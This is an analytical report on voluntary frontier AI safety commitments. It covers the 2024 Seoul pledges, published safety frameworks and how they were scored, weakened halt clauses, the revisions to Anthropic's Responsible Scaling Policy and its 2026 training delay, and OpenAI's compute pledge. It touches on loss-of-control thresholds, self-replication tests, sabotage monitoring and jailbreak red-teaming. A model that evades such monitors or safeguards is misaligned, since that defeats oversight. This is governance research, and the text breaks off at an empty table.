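The fourth paragraph adds a rule for withholding a model, which the White House commitments lacked. The Seoul signatories would go ahead only "if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and "in the extreme" they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt but thought other regulation would have to accompany it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

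The qualifying phrases leave each company in charge at every step. "If they assess" lets a company judge whether its own model has become too dangerous, and the text doesn't define "the extreme". "As appropriate", which occurs four times, lets companies decide whether to assess a model during training, consider evaluations, consult their governments about thresholds, and share confidential details with those governments. Companies also choose the thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough may never have to stop.

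This freedom has limits. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold too vague to check does not meet the commitment. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must publicly explain the change and their reasons.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Companies slightly behind the leaders can therefore avoid them, much as they could under one reading of the White House's original scope clause.

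The signatories also affirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments. Nine of the 16 had already made those commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

### Who published a framework

The commitments named nobody to check compliance, but they required companies to publish a document by a deadline, so outsiders could check. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the 16 original signatories against a deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

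Some of those ten had published something. Meta had released a framework a week before the deadline, and xAI had issued a draft. An early 2025 version of METR's list of such documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six of the original signatories without a framework for severe risks, which suggests that about four of the ten had published one that the Midas Project considered incomplete. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

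Four more companies joined after the summit: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax. The British government added organisations to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories.

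| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a detailed framework before signing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published their first framework later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published a related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

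IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

None of the six companies in the last row had published a framework ten months after the deadline. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said in May 2024 that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of the "crucial responsibility" of ensuring AI safety. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute did not assess the other four.

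Even so, there is better evidence that this promise changed companies' behaviour than that the White House commitments did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies only three original signatories with detailed policies before the summit. Seven others wrote one afterwards, most of them by early 2025. Anna Makanju of OpenAI described the agreement as a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like those in the framework her company already had. For the leading companies, then, the main effect was that their rivals were asked to adopt similar policies.

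The pledge was probably not the only reason companies published frameworks, because European law was also moving towards requiring them. As a rough comparison, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the pledge and had no frameworks in mid-2026, but Mistral and Zhipu, which had promised to publish them, had none either.

### xAI's late framework

xAI published its draft in February 2025 and its final framework in August, six months after the deadline. In between, in July, it released Grok 4. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded thresholds in the draft. The final version no longer contained those thresholds.

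xAI could say that a draft did not bind it, and it may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen. But it gave no clear reason for removing them, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain such changes. A company that finishes its framework after releasing the model can choose thresholds that the model has already passed or failed.

The final version was also weaker in other ways. In February xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give approved outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases to "we may notify". The missing safety report for Grok 4 also went against xAI's commitment to share evaluation results.

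The August framework sets numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. These conditions apply to the model's behavior with safeguards in place, whereas the thresholds xAI dropped applied to its capabilities.

### How much the frameworks contain

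A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. In a study at the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the content of all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and setting out who makes and checks decisions.

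A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework covered it. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median, and xAI and Nvidia each scored 16%. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with 11%, 10% and 8%.

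Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision on each of the 65 criteria from any of the 12 frameworks. One criterion is whether managers have a committee dedicated to risk. G42 scored 90% because it had set up a governance board that includes its head of technology risk and its general counsel. Meta scored 25%, Amazon 10%, and the other nine companies zero, so the hypothetical company gets 90% on this criterion. Its weighted total across all the criteria is 54%, three times the median.

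Most companies could therefore promise far more without inventing anything new. But a promise that suits G42 may be harder for OpenAI to make. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because their models are further from dangerous thresholds. Naver, for example, committed to testing its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Such promises are easier to make when a company doesn't expect the tests to stop a release.

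#### Undefined limits and optional steps

The companies did worst at analysing risk, the subject of their central promise in Seoul. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some described the scale of harm they wanted to prevent. xAI set the level at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

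None of the companies' thresholds combined the severity of harm with its probability, so nobody can tell whether a company would release a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster, or how high the chance would have to be for it to refuse. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. The Seoul signatories had also agreed to take advice from "trusted actors" on their thresholds, but almost none described seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

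Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Companies also tend to promise future safeguards without saying what they will be. This is most noticeable for the risk of losing control of a model, where the median score for safeguards was 6%. Stelling and colleagues accept that some vagueness is reasonable here, because researchers do not yet know which methods will work. Still, the vagueness prevents outsiders from judging whether a company is prepared.

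#### Missing oversight

High-risk industries usually separate the people who assess a danger from those who profit from ignoring it. Few AI companies describe such a separation. Only Anthropic documented in any detail a senior officer responsible for its framework. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver described a strong role for a board committee.

All 12 also scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company can therefore edit or withhold an unwelcome report without breaking any promise in its framework.

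The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether a model can go ahead. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this, and six of those, including Meta and Microsoft, scored 75%. They mostly said who makes the decision, but gave few people the standing to challenge it.

#### Promises that weakened in revision

Google DeepMind announced the third version of its framework in September 2025 under the title *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The new version added coverage of harmful manipulation and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend), but Stelling and colleagues found that several existing passages had become less precise.

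| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress much faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress much faster than "historical rates" |
| The company's written case that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
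| Comparison with competitors | None | Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models |

An outsider could have tested a model's effect on research against the first threshold in the table. The threshold that replaced it gives no comparison period and no example of a speed that would meet it.

Stelling and colleagues saw no clear justification for Google DeepMind's weaker wording. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its text because it learned something or because it lowered its standards. The change does not prove that Google DeepMind became less careful, since its internal rules may be stricter than its public ones.

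#### What the scores leave out

These scores, like the White House ones, depend on what companies publish, so a careless company can score well by making promises it does not keep. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind because its framework describes possible disasters and Meta's monitoring of released models in more detail. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers companies' conduct, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

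The comparison with aviation and nuclear power also keeps the scores low. Those industries developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents, and some methods AI companies would need do not yet exist. Anthropic's 34% does not mean it takes a third of the necessary precautions. The differences between companies and between versions of the same framework are more informative than the totals.

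Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. This matters for the 54% figure because G42 had the top score on several criteria, including the one for a risk committee, where the next-best score was 25%.

Some of the scoring is also open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues concluded that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's limit of one answer per 20 restricted questions looks like one. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check cases like this.

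### Four promises to halt

Of all the Seoul commitments, the promise to halt development and deployment could hurt a company most. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks have both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So by the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had a framework that covered both parts of the promise.

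METR also counts conditions that differ greatly in strength, as the wording from four companies shows.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Earlier versions contained commitments to pause | Version 3.0 lists circumstances in which it will consider the risk acceptable "for further development or deployment" |
| Meta | In 2025, "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated" | Outside reviewers judged the commitment weaker in 2026 |
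| Microsoft | In 2025, "we will pause development and deployment" if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | No revision on METR's list by December 2025 |
| xAI | The February 2025 draft used "would" for its commitments | In August 2025, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

Microsoft's clause is the plainest. Under it, the company "will" pause both development and deployment until it has found a way to deal with the risk. Microsoft still decides whether it has reduced the risk enough, but if it concludes that it hasn't, the clause leaves it little room to continue.

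Meta's clause is firm once it applies, but a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the dangerous scenarios in the framework. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta's model may not reach that threshold, however dangerous it is.

When a model reaches the threshold, Meta also starts an investigation that may end with development resuming. It first pauses and tries to reduce the risk, then looks for other obstacles that would prevent a disaster, such as a step that the model cannot help with. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model, which may move the model to a lower category. Meta promises to stop further development only if it finds no such obstacles, and the stop lasts until it has adequate safeguards. The review could correct a false alarm, but Meta conducts it while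 also wanting to release the model. For models in the category below critical, Meta's rule is "do not release".

The passages METR quotes from the third version of Google DeepMind's framework describe when the company will consider a risk acceptable, but contain no direct promise to stop. They introduce the conditions with "if, for example", so other conditions may also suffice. One way to meet the security condition is to match the protection of other models with similar capabilities, so Google DeepMind could meet it with poor protection if competitors protected their models poorly too.

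xAI's clause is the weakest of the four. It permits a shutdown without requiring one, and applies only when the company considers a risk "material and unjustifiable". METR did not find any condition for halting development in xAI's framework. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for its halt policy, level with Meta and above Microsoft, which scored 25% or less. On the operative words alone, Microsoft's promise is much stronger.

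Competitors' behaviour affects several of these clauses. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure their risks against one another, the first to lower its standards makes it easier for the rest to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Seoul promise to halt makes no exception for what rivals do, but companies may consider "other relevant risk factors" when they define their thresholds, which allows them to take competitors' behaviour into account there.

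By mid-2026, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index thought the promises had weakened further. One said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. The reviewers also found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about releasing the model, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not neutral on the subject, but the seven reviewers were independent experts.

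Meta's overall grade in the same index rose from a D to a D+. Its framework now describes risks in more detail, but Meta also weakened its promise to stop if it could not control them.

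## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first of these companies to promise a pause, in September 2023, and it dropped the promise in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed its next model anyway. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's behavior with and without a pause pledge.

### The policy of 2023

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The levels concerned only catastrophes that a model directly caused, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

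A chess program or a language model from 2018 belonged at ASL-1 and needed no special safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but didn't yet add significantly to the risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

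If a model reached the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's protections against theft ready before more training, and its protections against misuse ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

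Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. It did not count ordinary competition as such an emergency, and wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

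### How ASL-3 could stop a training run

The 2023 text sets out the procedure for ASL-3 in detail.

1. Anthropic tests a model each time its effective compute grows fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power.
2. The model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic also counts abilities that someone could unlock for less than 1% of the original training cost, because a thief could do the same.
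3. If a test gives a warning and the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues training. If they aren't ready, it pauses and checks whether the test was too sensitive.
4. If the danger is real, training stays paused until the measures are in place. If the model has already passed the level, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.
5. Before release, leading experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get useful help from the model. Anthropic can release it only if they fail.

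The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected a model to become dangerous. If a model only just avoided a warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a third below the danger level.

Anthropic did not follow all of this. According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that its tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and in other rounds it had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk from each lapse to be minimal. It then dropped the fixed margin and extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that the shorter interval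 led to rushed tests. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but it responded to two of them by relaxing the rules.

### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic most clearly applied the policy in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. By then, the relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

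Anthropic appears to have added safeguards without proof that its models had crossed the thresholds in its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some models had clearly approached the thresholds but that it was unsure whether they had passed them. In such cases it added the safeguards as a precaution.

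The most important addition was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also controlled which trusted users could bypass the classifiers, paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and tightened security around the weights. Its October 2024 plans had included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to detect intruders.

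Anthropic described the burden on its operations as "reasonable" but gave no figure. The 2025 policy gives a rough indication, estimating that meeting the security standard would require 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks. That is a substantial commitment for a company competing to release models quickly.

Anthropic wrote that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy, which is some of the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed a company's conduct. The account comes from the company, and Anthropic might have built something similar anyway to avoid being blamed for a biological attack. But the policy turned a general concern into a condition for release, which gave the people working on safeguards a claim on the company's time and money.

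#### The narrower security standard

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it switched on the safeguards, Anthropic reduced the range of people they had to stop from stealing a model. The previous version of the standard had explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one left out all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The safeguards still had to stop other employees, who were less well placed to steal a model.

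Anthropic argued that its main concern was large numbers of people getting dangerous help, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a stolen model. It also thought that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic saw a significant risk of catastrophe if a malicious group stole even one ASL-3 model. The timing is also open to criticism, because the version of 14 May still described all of Anthropic's models as ASL-2, which means the company narrowed the standard at most 17 days before having to meet it. Anthropic might have met the earlier standard anyway, and Wang and colleagues found that it had an insider-threat programme. But a company that can change a requirement just before it applies can avoid a pause without breaking its promise.

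### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the new version contains no general promise to pause when safeguards fall behind. A comparison of three versions shows that some of this change had already happened by 2025.

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures that are equally safe; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
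| A competitor with weak safeguards | No excuse for Anthropic to take the same risk | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements | Anthropic will not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone |
| More capable models | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Specify safeguards before training or deploying a model that reaches a threshold | No fixed list of safeguards; developers should make "a strong argument" that the risk is low |
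| Theft by hostile states | To be settled with ASL-4 | Protection required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises research into stronger security |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances to support one | Tell staff and others inside the company that pauses may happen | No equivalent clause |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | Summaries of tests and safeguards at release | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus a roadmap of safety goals |

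The most striking change is in how Anthropic would respond to less careful competitors. In 2023 the company rejected the argument that someone else's dangerous model could justify its own. By 2025 it might accept that argument if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The 2026 version made competitors central to the policy.

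#### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and release. Both involve models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, all the competitors with similar models can make strong arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic must then match their overall protection before going ahead.

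The rules leave a large gap between these situations. Neither applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, although commercial pressure to continue would be strongest then. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether the evidence about its competitors is good enough. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

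*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which the first rule works. Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that its new model is unsafe, so it stops. The delay costs it perhaps $2 billion in market value a day, which pushes it towards the cheapest technical fixes. The case illustrates why even a binding rule might lead to a short pause and a weak fix.

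#### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic kept some obligations that apply regardless of what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic promised to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic must also report on its models' ability to sabotage its work and on how it monitors those models.

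In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating the same danger anyway, it must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's policy. The reports may reveal reasoning that a simple statement of compliance would leave out.

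Anthropic must have outside experts review a report only if it covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and the company has removed important information from the public version. In February 2026 the company did not think its models required such a review, though it was running trials. In April it gave the Trust power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a model.

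By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. One change, made in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought it should, even if the policy did not require it. The company was about to use that freedom, which had never been in doubt.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The most careful developer would stop while less careful ones continued, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

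The argument is plausible, but it depends on how close the competitors are and what the pause achieves. A company might lose little influence by pausing briefly to fix a security flaw, but an indefinite pause might leave it unable to compete. Also, if every company believes it is the careful one, then under this argument none of them is responsible for stopping.

In its review, Anthropic gave three more specific reasons:

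- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, better models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade them to act, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
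- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The first reason is a weaker case for dropping the pause than it looks, because Anthropic already had a rule for ambiguous tests. It would assume that the model had crossed the threshold, and it had followed that rule successfully with ASL-3. The ambiguity mainly hurt its efforts to persuade others. The third reason is stronger, because a company that cannot build the required protection would have to pause indefinitely or lower the requirement. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

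A board member defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. But a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when a company will find the case for flexibility most persuasive. Under the new text, Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the text contained almost no meaningful commitments about whether to release a model.

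That criticism applies more to release decisions than to the policy as a whole. Anthropic still has to maintain certain protections, publish its reasoning and report changes, but these requirements don't prevent it from releasing any model it wants to.

#### The "race to the top"

Anthropic had hoped that its policy would make competitors more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this the "race to the top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is workable and others copy it to attract staff and customers. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

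Anthropic points out in its review that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. The timing fits the theory that Anthropic influenced them, but Anthropic had borrowed the approach from METR, then called ARC Evals, and the British government was urging all the leading developers to adopt such policies. The two companies may have been responding to METR and the government as well.

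Amodei acknowledges that staying in the lead gives a company more influence over others but speeds up the whole field too. Competition can also weaken safeguards. Google DeepMind had softened its halt clause five months before Anthropic removed its own.

### Checking the roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals in place of fixed requirements for future models. It describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) lists every change to the roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording, so outsiders can check the changes against it.

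| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Begin unconventional research into extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Chose and began two projects by 2 April, later postponed part of one, and in October judged both "broadly achieved" |
| Study how keeping customers' data could improve safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, then decided not to set a further goal |
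| Check that Claude's training matches its constitution, the public document describing how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired the goal on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bug hunters | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

The jailbreak goal is the most convincing success. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with people competing for bounties. The comparison covered eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had specified in advance that it would compare the two sets of findings, but it judged the results itself and, as of October, had not published a fuller account.

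Ten days before a 15 May deadline for its security research, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September to free resources for other security work. It then built test versions of highly isolated computer systems, but did not focus on the physical security controls mentioned in the original goal. Anthropic gave reasons for both decisions, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they weakened their frameworks.

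Anthropic's handling of the constitution goal is more worrying. The company had planned to check a representative sample of its training data regularly for conflicts with the constitution, but it stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment (whether the model reliably behaves as intended) less extensively than planned. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, but retiring the goal left the roadmap with no dated alignment goal. In the same roadmap, Anthropic suggests that its models might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

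Outsiders can therefore check the dates and notice when Anthropic drops or rewrites a goal, but they usually cannot judge the quality of the work. Parts of the roadmap are secret, including some security information. Anthropic also aims to achieve only "a strong majority" of the improvements listed under its largest remaining security goal, due in July 2027.

The new form is easier to follow than a promise about a future danger level, because something comes due every few months. But the goals concern safeguards that Anthropic intends to build, and missing one does not oblige the company to stop training or hold back a model.

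### The delay of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Amodei published two essays arguing that AI development needed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to employees'. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and had begun working with them by November. The White House accord of 2026 recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

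The second essay, published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation. Amodei wanted the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, to limit how quickly AI can be used to build its own successors, and to control the overall pace of progress. He also described what Anthropic was already doing:

- It had paused model launches, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
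- It had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks.
- It would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported.

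Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. The company could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Because the companies are so close, Anthropic will probably rarely have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay under version 3.0.

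Amodei suggested that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help to build the next one. Anthropic's trial wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of that.

#### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can see whether Anthropic releases a new frontier model, but the pretraining delay is much harder to confirm because outsiders would need to know when the company had originally planned to start. A company can also describe a delay caused by a chip shortage or unfinished research as a safety measure. Nothing in Nolan's or Lotz's reporting suggests that Anthropic did this, but neither cites independent confirmation of the original schedule.

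The same problem affects the 14-day wait and the staff transfers. Both happen inside the company, so for now the public has to rely mainly on Amodei's word. Embedded evaluators could check them if Anthropic gives the evaluators access to training records and lets them publish what they find.

That includes his statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Rumours had spread the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or based on mistakes.

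Other pressures on Anthropic are easier to document. The company had just gone public, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Calls for new restrictions were also growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift. The delay may have reflected concern about the next model, a wish to answer critics, an effort to influence legislation, or some combination of these.

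Investors did not seem troubled by the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market next opened. One morning's trading is not enough to measure the cost of a delay, and the price may have moved for other reasons. Still, the rise weakens the assumption that investors will always punish a company for slowing down, at least when the pause is short.

### Whether the pledge predicted what Anthropic did

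The pause promise was in force for almost two and a half years. Anthropic's review of that period describes the ASL-3 safeguards as a success but mentions no pause. The company had the safeguards ready, so the hardest part of the promise was never tested. Nine months after giving up the promise, Anthropic chose to delay training for reasons much like those in the 2023 policy.

Neither the promise nor its absence predicted Anthropic's conduct well. This conclusion rests on one company and one announced delay, and conditions had changed a great deal. By 2026, Anthropic had more capable models, louder critics and public shareholders. It might have paused sooner, or for longer, if the old policy had still applied.

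Although Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise, it could also have influenced the delay. Over years of preparing for thresholds, the company had gained security staff, tests and a habit of treating safeguards as conditions for release, all of which make a voluntary delay easier. This effect cannot be measured from the public record, but because it is possible, the delay does not prove that the pledge was unnecessary.

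Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic could resume training only after it had put specified protections in place, and outsiders could have objected if it started without them. The 2026 delay instead lasts at least six weeks, and in January Anthropic will decide whether it is satisfied with its own progress.

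## OpenAI's promises on computing power and risk thresholds

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has been the main judge of whether it kept its safety promises. It made two big ones in 2023. In July it pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In December it published the Preparedness Framework, its procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or to develop further. Outsiders know far more about how OpenAI has applied the framework than about how it carried out the computing pledge, because they can see when it releases a model but can't see its computing budget. This is true even though the pledge gave an exact number and the framework left much to judgement.

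### What the computing pledge covered

The pledge appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Existing methods of making AI behave as intended depend on human supervision, and Sutskever and Leike did not expect people to be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They gave themselves four years to solve this problem by building an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

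Computing power was central to the plan. In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" meant that any compute it secured later would not count.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023. Its promise could mean 20 units every year, or 20 units spread evenly over four years, which is 5 a year.

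| Year of the pledge | Total supply | Share at 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
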